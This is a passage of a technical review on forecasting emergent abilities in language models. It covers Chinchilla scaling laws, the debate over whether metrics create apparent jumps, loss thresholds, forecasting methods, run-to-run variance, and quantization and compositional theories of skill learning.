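# Predicting emergent abilities in neural networks from measures other than size

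## Scaling laws, emergent abilities and what a better predictor must do

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on large amounts of text by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to slightly raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next.

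Larger networks and more text lower the average error regularly enough that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to small models and extrapolate it to large ones. Particular abilities improve less regularly. A family of models may score no better than chance on a task at every size up to a point, then do well at the next size. Developers would like to know about such a jump before they pay for the training run, and if the ability is dangerous, the public would too. Researchers have therefore looked for other quantities that might predict it: the network's architecture, the way it divides into modules during training, the information its components share, the geometry of its weights, and the circuits that form inside it before the ability appears. Judging these predictors requires knowing what scaling laws already predict and what counts as a jump.

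### The scaling-law formula

Scaling laws for language models relate four quantities. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). For ordinary language models, C is about 6ND, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Loss, L, is the model's average error in predicting text, calculated by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token. A model that gives the right token a probability of about 14% has a loss of 2 on that token. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 has a loss of 10.37.

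The standard formula comes from DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla, which Hoffmann et al. (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Large Language Model Training*, described:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

The first term, e, is a fitted constant (not the number 2.718). It stands for the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since human text is never fully predictable. The term a/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and b/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and the exponents α and β set how fast.

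Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the results of 245 training runs off one of DeepMind's published graphs, set aside five outliers and refitted the formula. They got e = 1.8172, a = 482.01, α = 0.3478, b = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these exponents, ten times the parameters divides the size term by about 2.2, and ten times the tokens divides the data term by about 2.3. For three example models the arithmetic gives:

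| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.99 |

Training the 70-billion-parameter model takes the same compute as training the 280-billion-parameter model, about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. The smaller model performs slightly better because the larger one is trained on too little text.

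The formula is less reliable than its four decimal places suggest. DeepMind's original fit stopped before it converged and implied an ideal of about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the refit implies about 20. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, as the published paper did, changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that two generic regression methods, a small neural network and a kernel regression, fitted the same data better than the two-variable formula. A further variable added to the formula may therefore seem to help only because it compensates for flaws in the formula's shape.

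### Emergent abilities

Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, so it can fall smoothly while a skill that affects few of those tokens is absent at first and appears later.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave this pattern its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones have it. In their description, performance stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above random, so the rise could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models. For example, on a set of arithmetic problems, mostly three-digit addition and subtraction, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

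Newer models show the same pattern. The Delphi models, a series spanning twelve compute budgets, stay at the noise floor on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, until about 10^22 FLOPs. The largest, at 10^23 FLOPs, solves 25.9%. Scores near zero leave no trend to extrapolate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary fit to the smaller models missed the largest model's score by 13 percentage points.

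Researchers can also misjudge why performance stays near chance as models grow. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general design, by scaling it to 540 billion parameters.

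All of these jumps occur along model scale, where every point on the curve is a different, fully trained model. A jump can also occur during the training of a single model, as researchers test successive checkpoints. The best-known case is grokking. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post, reproduces the classic example of a network learning division in modular arithmetic. Its accuracy on the training problems becomes perfect early, while its accuracy on unseen problems stays trivial for far longer and then climbs steeply. The two kinds of jump must be forecast differently, because researchers can look inside a network before it jumps during training, whereas a larger network that has not been trained yet can only be judged from its design or from smaller related models.

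(Some researchers use "emergence" in another sense, for a whole that carries information its parts do not; that is a property of a system's organisation, and it need not involve a jump.)

### Can the metric create the jump?

Suppose the answer to a question is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

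| Per-token accuracy | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Across the table, per-token accuracy rises by about a third and the score rises about twentyfold. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, the chance of a right answer is 0.1%, so a model would most likely get none of a hundred questions right. If per-token accuracy improved steadily with model size, a plot of the score against size would stay near zero and then rise sharply.

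This is the core of the objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). In the paper's mathematical model, the loss per token falls smoothly as the network grows. The chance of getting one token right is exp(−loss), and the chance of getting k tokens right in a row is exp(−k × loss). Plotted against network size, the second curve bends more sharply for longer answers. The number of wrong tokens is nearly linear in the per-token error rate, as in the last column of the table. The paper concedes that tokens are not really independent and offers the model as an approximation.

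They tested it on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must change, add or delete to reach the right answer, the curve became smooth. With many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact-match accuracy. Of the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics: exact match, and whether the model's top choice was the correct option. They also produced apparent "emergent" abilities in image networks, for instance by counting only reconstructions whose error fell below a cutoff.

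The metric can therefore create a jump, but it is harder to say whether it created most of the reported ones. Four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, are weak evidence that a curve is smooth, and the 92% may partly reflect how common the two metrics are. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### What survives the objection

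Part of the reply comes from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which points out that a model that can almost do a task is hardly more useful than one that cannot do it at all. A partial-credit score can also give high marks to answers that are badly wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 differs from the correct one by a single token but is out by 7,000. If the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, forecasters still need to predict its jump. A smooth metric helps only if they can find it beforehand and know how to convert it into that score. For a long chain of reasoning, as Windows on Theory notes, nobody may know how to break the task into predictable steps until a model has solved it.

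The rest of the reply is that some jumps remain when the metric changes, though the early evidence for this was mixed. Wei and colleagues rescored three of their tasks with metrics that give partial credit for overlap with the right answer, such as BLEU and ROUGE, and still saw jumps. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed by simulation that a small change in the per-token error rate also changes BLEU and ROUGE scores a lot.

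Later results are harder to attribute to the way models are scored. Berti and colleagues report that the jumps persisted when Du and colleagues tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct option. They also describe work by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into web text and found abrupt transitions in how much of the biographies a model learned. These transitions were visible in the loss itself. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, cannot solve with fewer than a minimum number of layers, however one scores it.

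*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers the most interesting answer, because it changes what there is to predict. The researchers trained small transformers on addition, with 200 differently seeded runs at each size, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, depending on whether they had learned to generalise. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. They found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times, each time training it further on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions.

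Published curves usually show one run per size. On this account, a jump in such a curve can be real for each run, while the size at which it appears can still depend partly on luck. Nobody has trained a frontier-sized model from scratch hundreds of times to see whether it behaves the same way.

My own reading aside, the two camps disagree less than their titles suggest.

The choice of metric can explain many of the jumps in arithmetic and multiple-choice scores, but not all. Even where it does, forecasting remains a problem for anyone who needs the whole answer to be right.

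### Why parameter count is a poor axis

Plots of emergence often use the number of parameters as the x-axis, which leaves out other differences between models, such as how much data they were trained on. Hoffmann et al. trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher (280 billion) but on four times as much data, and Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. Model families also differ greatly in the number of training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at one or two and Chinchilla at 20. Developers now train some small models far past that ratio because small models are cheaper to run.

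Data quality and architecture matter too. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM was above chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion were near it, even though PaLM had used less compute. They suggest two possible explanations: better training data, with more code and more languages, and design differences, such as the way PaLM splits numbers into digits. They had no experiment that separated these causes. Loss is a better basis than size for comparing models, but it is hard to compare between model families because they train on different mixtures of text.

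### Describing, moving together and giving notice

Size leaves so much out that it is reasonable to look at the network itself. Structural measures vary greatly in what they can contribute.

At the least, a measure other than size can describe a finished model. For example, a researcher can compute how strongly a trained network divides into groups of units. The result may help explain how the network works, but it doesn't show when the network acquired an ability.

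A measure can also correlate with an ability across checkpoints or model sizes. Such correlations are common because many properties of a network drift in one direction throughout training, so two of them can track each other closely even if they are otherwise unrelated. And if a measure changes direction at the same checkpoint as accuracy, running the test would have been just as informative.

To predict a jump in ability, a measure must use only what is available before the jump and help narrow down whether or when it will come. A measure can improve early without doing this. In the six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the loss on the correct answers was already improving while accuracy was still at chance, but they could not work out from it the scale at which accuracy would jump. Measures can also be picked in hindsight. CSET observes that researchers devised the smooth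 metrics only after the jumps were known, and the same can happen with measures of structure, since among enough candidates, one will change around the time of the jump. A fair test fixes the measure and its threshold first, applies them to new runs, and counts false alarms as well as hits.

A measure predicts an ability only if it signals the ability before it appears, and a useful predictor must also improve on what loss and compute already provide. Differences between seeds leave room for such an improvement. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, some runs succeeded and others failed despite having the same size, architecture and training set-up. No formula in N and D can distinguish those runs, but a measurement taken inside each network might.

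## How well loss and compute already predict jumps

Forecasts that use only size, data and loss have improved a good deal since 2022, so a measure of a network's structure now has a stronger baseline to beat.

### Forecasting in two steps

Forecasters usually do better if they first predict a loss and then convert it into a test score, rather than predicting the score directly from compute. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues tried this on eight multiple-choice tests in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They forecast the scores of two target models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. To make the forecasts, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. Training the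 ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models.

For the first step they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the "task loss", which is a model's error on the correct answers to the test's own questions. For the second they fitted an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L is the task loss, b is the accuracy floor (roughly the score from guessing), a is how far accuracy can rise above that floor, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway through that rise, and k sets the steepness. Since accuracy rises as loss falls, k is negative when a is positive.

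Chaining the two steps gave an average error of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The error was under 2 points for both targets on four tests, including MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step, the average error was over 30 points. The more a test's loss varied between the last checkpoints of a small model, the worse the forecast was for that test.

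These are good results, but the ladder did not have to predict performance beyond a jump from models below it. Models can answer MMLU in its usual form, by picking a letter from A to D, only at several billion parameters. The researchers instead compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer, which works for small models.

If every small model scores at chance, the scores barely constrain the S-curve. For example, two curves for a four-option test could both have a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and k = −10, but have halfway points at losses of 1.0 and 0.7. At a loss of 1.5 they give 25.5% and 25.0%, a difference few tests could detect, but at a loss of 0.85 they give 86% and 39%. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran into this problem with the Qwen2.5 models. An S-curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly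 100% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 12%.

### A threshold in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted the models' scores on 12 sets of questions against pretraining loss (the loss on the training text), and models of different sizes fell on the same curve.

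On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. Size alone did not determine which models scored above chance on these four. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did so when trained on 3 trillion tokens, while models with up to 6 billion parameters did not when trained on at most 500 billion.

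A fixed threshold in loss explains why an ability seems to need a certain size. With the amount of text held constant, the scaling law reduces to:

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L∞ takes in both the constant e and the data term, since neither depends on size, and N₀ is another constant. If the ability appears once L drops below a threshold η, it appears at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

At the model size where the ability appears, the score curve has a kink but the loss curve does not. More training text lowers L∞, the loss that the curve approaches as models grow, so the same ability then appears in a smaller model.

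The threshold also remained under the Brier score, a continuous metric that adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. The score improved before the threshold, but got no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options 25%.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports the idea in a much simpler setting, with small models that had to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models learned to do so from fewer training examples, but one recall ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 at every size, and another at slightly over 0.1. In one set-up, the smallest model differed by about 0.02. Since the two abilities had different thresholds, the threshold shared by Du's four tests is probably not a general constant.

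Du and colleagues read the threshold off models that had already crossed it, which limits its use for forecasting. A developer can use it to predict when the next model family will learn to solve GSM8K problems, provided the training text and tokenizer stay the same, but not to locate the threshold for an ability that no model has yet.

### Loss tracks capability while the data stay fixed

Du's models all had nearly the same architecture. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined whether the relationship survives a change of design. Using over 6,000 checkpoints, they compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to common tests, and varied one ingredient of training at a time. Their most drastic change of architecture was from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which processes text by updating a running internal state. The following models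 had each seen about 8 billion tokens:

| Model | Training text | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 417 million | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba, 421 million | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama, 417 million | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| Mamba, 421 million | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| Llama, 417 million | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
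| Mamba, 421 million | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

The relationship between a model's loss on general text and its performance on MMLU answers depends heavily on the training text. Models trained on The Pile have the lowest loss on general text but do far worse on MMLU answers than models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Architecture has little effect on the relationship, and model size, context length and optimiser settings have almost none.

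If two designs with the same loss on the same text have the same abilities, a structural measure can forecast an ability only by forecasting the loss. The experiment does not quite establish this premise, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the answers rather than accuracy. Mamba's loss on one science test followed the expected curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. They also note that models that share weights between their input and output layers, and models that gain layers during training, may be exceptions.

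Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the relationship the "perplexity–capability correspondence" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). They checked it using accuracy, with two transformer designs of 4 to 134 million parameters. On several easy tests, accuracy followed the same trend with perplexity in both designs. As long as the data do not change, a researcher who only wants a better model can therefore work on the loss and ignore the tests, but the correspondence is less useful for predicting what the model will be able to do.

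Even forecasting loss takes more care than most researchers give it. In the same experiments, small models were very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size produced no usable scaling law; an accurate one required 256. Repeated fits agreed near the data but gave widely different values for the loss that would remain at infinite scale. Badly tuned small models may explain some of the irregularity in published scaling curves.

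### How often the trend is smooth

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in an earlier scaling study. On 18 of them, or 39%, the score followed a simple function of the loss closely enough to extrapolate. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds of failure:

| Behaviour | What happens to the score as loss falls |
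|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then climbs steeply |

Only the last of these is a jump, but a forecaster looking at a flat curve can't tell whether it is trendless or about to break through.

The choice of validation text used to measure loss can also reverse a conclusion. When Lourie and colleagues plotted scores on CoQA, a test of questions in conversation, against loss on C4, models trained on the RedPajama collection looked better than models trained on C4. When they used loss on computer code instead, the C4 models looked better. They also compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second study that had used similar training text, and three of the trends looked different. CommonsenseQA scores went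 up and down in one study and improved cleanly in the other. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and one strict definition of "predictable". An S-curve can fit a breakthrough task well once scores have started to rise, and Bhagia's use of task loss instead of general loss avoids having to choose a validation text. Still, these were ordinary, popular tests, and most of them were not predictable by that definition. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which drops the fixed formula, also describes predicting task scores as an unsolved problem.

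### Seeing a jump from below

A model often scores zero only because the test is too coarse to register rare successes. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until one or two pass, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. It estimates the success rate as passes divided by attempts.

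They then needed a curve to extrapolate. As in Schaeffer and colleagues' model, the chance of a whole correct answer is exp(−loss), with the loss summed over its tokens. If that loss shrinks towards zero as a power of model size, the success rate is

P = exp(−c × N^(−α))

and log(−log P) is a straight line when plotted against log N.

The researchers fitted this line to models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a version that fitted each problem separately predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the true rate was 5.990%. Such a close match was partly luck. With a second series of models the forecast was 4.40% against a true 4.28%, and on Emoji Movie, where the model must guess a film from emojis, it was 0.31% against 0.26%. The target model was also close in scale to the fitted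 ones. Because training tokens grew in proportion to size, it took only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

The method worked poorly on eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns in the prompt. On five of them, the success rate pulled away from the straight line at an increasing rate, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest models never passed, so points were missing. Hu and colleagues also proved that if a task takes several steps that must all go right, and each step follows the scaling law, the combined success rate bends the other way because the hardest step increasingly limits it. The usual explanation for a jump, that the task takes several such steps, therefore does not fit the acceleration.

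They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits, each a group of components that offers one way to solve the task. A circuit that starts out worse but improves faster eventually takes over, and the trend steepens. A two-circuit formula fit the curves better, but it also has more free parameters, and each task had only 20 questions, so this explanation is little more than a hypothesis.

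Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that it makes the jump appear in weaker models, and in even weaker ones when there are more examples. They worked backwards from this shift to forecast where the jump would occur in models that hadn't been fine-tuned.

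They first took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model called OpenLLaMA and fine-tuned each on different numbers of examples. They described the resulting scores with a flat line that turns upward at a loss of E:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the floor and A the slope after the turn. The turning point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n, through what they call an emergence law:

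E(n) = k × (log n)^α + C

After fitting all of this together, they set n to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

They checked the forecasts against OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 nats of the real one (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). They also left out the later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method could predict. On MMLU, the first model to show the ability needed 4.3 times the compute of the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

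For models that are already large, an error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in size. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear once the loss was 0.15 nats lower, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No larger LLaMA 2 exists, so nobody can check the forecast.

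Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that a flat overall score can hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions. They sorted the questions of MMLU and five other tests by difficulty and compared 56 models. As model size increased, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell, and rose again. These trends roughly cancelled out until the overall score jumped.

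One hard question asks where heat "doesn't" flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave 29% to an option that would be right without the negation and 18% to the correct one.

Wu and Lo fitted the easy and hard questions separately, using only models below the jump, and averaged the two forecasts. They report that this captured the later rise on three tests. However, to decide which models were below the jump, they located it by eye on the full curve, which a forecaster would not have had.

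The longest forecasts so far come from giving small models help. Van Adrichem and colleagues showed models part of a worked solution, showed them the solution with some words hidden, or mixed their token predictions with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that scored near zero without it. They fitted an S-shaped surface to accuracy against compute and help, and used its value at zero help as the forecast.

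With the third kind of hint, researchers used models trained on at most 10^20 FLOPs to predict the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times the compute to within 3 points. Across five model families and three tests, forecasts using the first two kinds had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for an ordinary fit. The approach needs correct worked solutions, and only one of the five families was a series of models of increasing scale trained with a single recipe. Even so, a structural measure that shows an ability is coming at twice the present compute would have been impressive in 2022, but researchers would now have to show what it adds to hints.

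### Identical runs with different outcomes

The hinting experiments suggest that variation between seeds limits all these methods. When van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over several seeds for most compute budgets, their GSM8K forecasts with the third kind of hint were off by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used one seed per budget.

Seeds matter so much near a jump because runs with the same settings can split into successes and failures, as they did in the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues. The latest version of their work, from February 2026, adds a test of grammar. The researchers trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the real English rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a shortcut based on word order. They then used new sentences to test which rule each network had learned. With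 three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70% accuracy. With six, most runs scored 100%, while some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the shortcut.

With only one run per size, a jump can therefore appear at almost any size. If the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes, and a developer trains one model at each, the first success comes at the smallest size 20% of the time, at the second 32%, at the third 29% and at the fourth 15%. In the remaining 4% of cases, no model succeeds. Two laboratories using the same recipe could accurately report different thresholds.

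Networks do seem to need a minimum size to generalise. In the addition experiments, no single-layer network generalised, however wide it was, and when the researchers varied depth, successes appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs at that size still failed, so a curve drawn from one run per size would usually show the jump well above the minimum. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast has to give both the probability that a run succeeds and its score if it does. The methods above give only a single expected score.

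### What loss leaves open

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a half-billion-parameter language model, training loss did not separate the successful runs from the failed ones, even though the data were fixed. The 80 runs split into distinct clusters on MMLU, even when measured by loss on the answers, but their training losses had a smooth distribution with a single peak.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests what a measurement inside the network might detect. It covers Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learned particular attention patterns (which earlier tokens its attention heads draw on). If a pattern starts to form noticeably before the score rises, measuring it could help predict the jump in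 that particular run.

Measures other than loss and compute could also help predict accelerated emergence. If a second circuit takes over as models grow, the scores of small models mostly reflect the first circuit, and no amount of sampling will show how fast the second is improving. Finding the second circuit would require examining the small models' components directly.

Abilities are harder to predict from loss when the training data changes. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. Even with loss measured on the same validation text, the second version acquired the abilities tested by MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss than the first. Their method predicted this order correctly on MMLU, but it required fine-tuning checkpoints of both versions. A structural measure would be more useful than loss if the same value signalled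 the same ability across different training sets.

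## Why a network's structure might decide when an ability appears

A structural measure can carry over from one training set to another only if structure is related to when abilities appear. Several theories suggest that it is. In these theories, an ability appears suddenly at a threshold in something more specific than size: how rarely text requires a skill, how many parts a task has, how many links join a set of concepts, or how much a network's internal states vary.

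### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, treat what a network learns as a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact, or the ability to continue a numbered list. They assume that a network has either learned a quantum or not, and that it learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that the frequency with which text calls on quanta follows a power law, so the kth quantum on the list helps with a share of predictions

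p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

If each prediction depends on one quantum, the loss on that prediction is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta has loss a on the predictions they cover and b on the rest. Adding these up gives approximately

L = a + c × n^(−α)

where c is a constant. Each quantum causes a jump on its own predictions, but the average over all predictions falls smoothly.

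Michaud and colleagues relate loss to network size by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so n is proportional to N and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). For data, they assume that a network needs a minimum number of examples of each quantum, which makes the excess loss fall as D^(−α/(α+1)). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which derives a joint law for parameters and unique data, notes that repeating the same text doesn't help because it adds no new rare skills.

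On this account, the rarer a skill is in the training text, the later it appears. The Pythia language models have an α of about 0.083. With that value, a skill that comes up a tenth as often as another needs ten times the data and about 8.4 times the parameters.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The hundredth most common subtask came up about 630 times less often than the most common one. Loss on each subtask dropped abruptly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built separate skills and power-law frequencies into the data.

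The evidence from language is much weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than one, which fits the theory only if most tokens depend on many quanta. To look for the quanta, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients (the parameter changes that would improve each prediction). Under the theory, group sizes should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08. The researchers measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with any α from 0.04 to 0.44.

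The theory also predicts how the two exponents of a scaling law are related, which allows a stricter test. The refitted Chinchilla formula has a parameter exponent of 0.348, so the data exponent should be 0.348/1.348, or 0.26, but the refit gives 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar error, finding that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which finishing one skill triggers the learning of the next. This model predicts equal exponents, which is closer to published results.

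Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a network learns is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the quantization model as a special case and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the model for treating skills as independent.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, drop the independence assumption. In their version, the time a network takes to learn a quantum q, given the set I of quanta it already has, is

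T_q(I) ∝ κ_q(I) / p_q

Here p_q is the share of examples that need q, and κ_q(I) is how hard q is to learn from the network's current state. For example, x^8 is easier to compute for a network that can already square numbers. In a test with 64 equally hard subtasks, networks tended to learn the frequent ones first (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time). In another test, some tasks were built from simpler ones. Networks learned the simpler tasks first when both kinds appeared about equally often, but they learned most of the compound tasks first when those appeared five times as often as the simpler ones, apparently by a direct shortcut. The data can therefore change both when a network learns a skill and what it builds the skill from.

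### Abilities made of several parts

If an ability needs k parts that work independently of each other, their success rates multiply, like those of the tokens in the ten-token answer. For five parts this gives:

| Success rate of each part | Success rate of the whole |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 77% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

A single weak part can make the whole fail most of the time. If four parts each succeed 95% of the time and a fifth succeeds 20% of the time, the whole succeeds 16% of the time. Raising only the weak part to 90% raises the whole to 73%, although the average success rate of the parts rises only from 80% to 94%.

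Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, turned this into a formula for training time. If a network has a chance p of learning each part at every step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has all k parts after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^k

If p is 1%, one part reaches a 50% chance after 69 steps, and five parts together reach it after 204. One part needs about 22 times as much training to reach 90% as to reach 10%, while five parts together need only about 4 times as much. The five-part ability therefore looks like a jump on a logarithmic axis, which scaling plots usually have. Counted in steps, though, its rise from 10% to 90% takes longer, about 286 steps against 219 for one part, so the formula mainly explains why a compound ability starts late.

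Okawa and colleagues tested the account on a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They trained it on pictures of simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size, using only four of the eight combinations. The model learned to generate combinations one change away from the training pictures at around the 20th pass through the data. It suddenly became able to generate the small blue triangle, two changes away, at around the 40th pass, when it learned to control colour.

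Each picture's score was the product of three classifiers' probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right, so the multiplicative curve was partly built into the score. Adding the probabilities instead gave a much smoother curve. The scoring does not explain the order in which the combinations appeared, or the delay over colour.

The formula also leaves out whether the parts are connected. It assumes that a network with all five parts can use them together. To allow for failures of connection, one can multiply the product by a further factor, c, the chance that the network passes the results of the parts to each other correctly:

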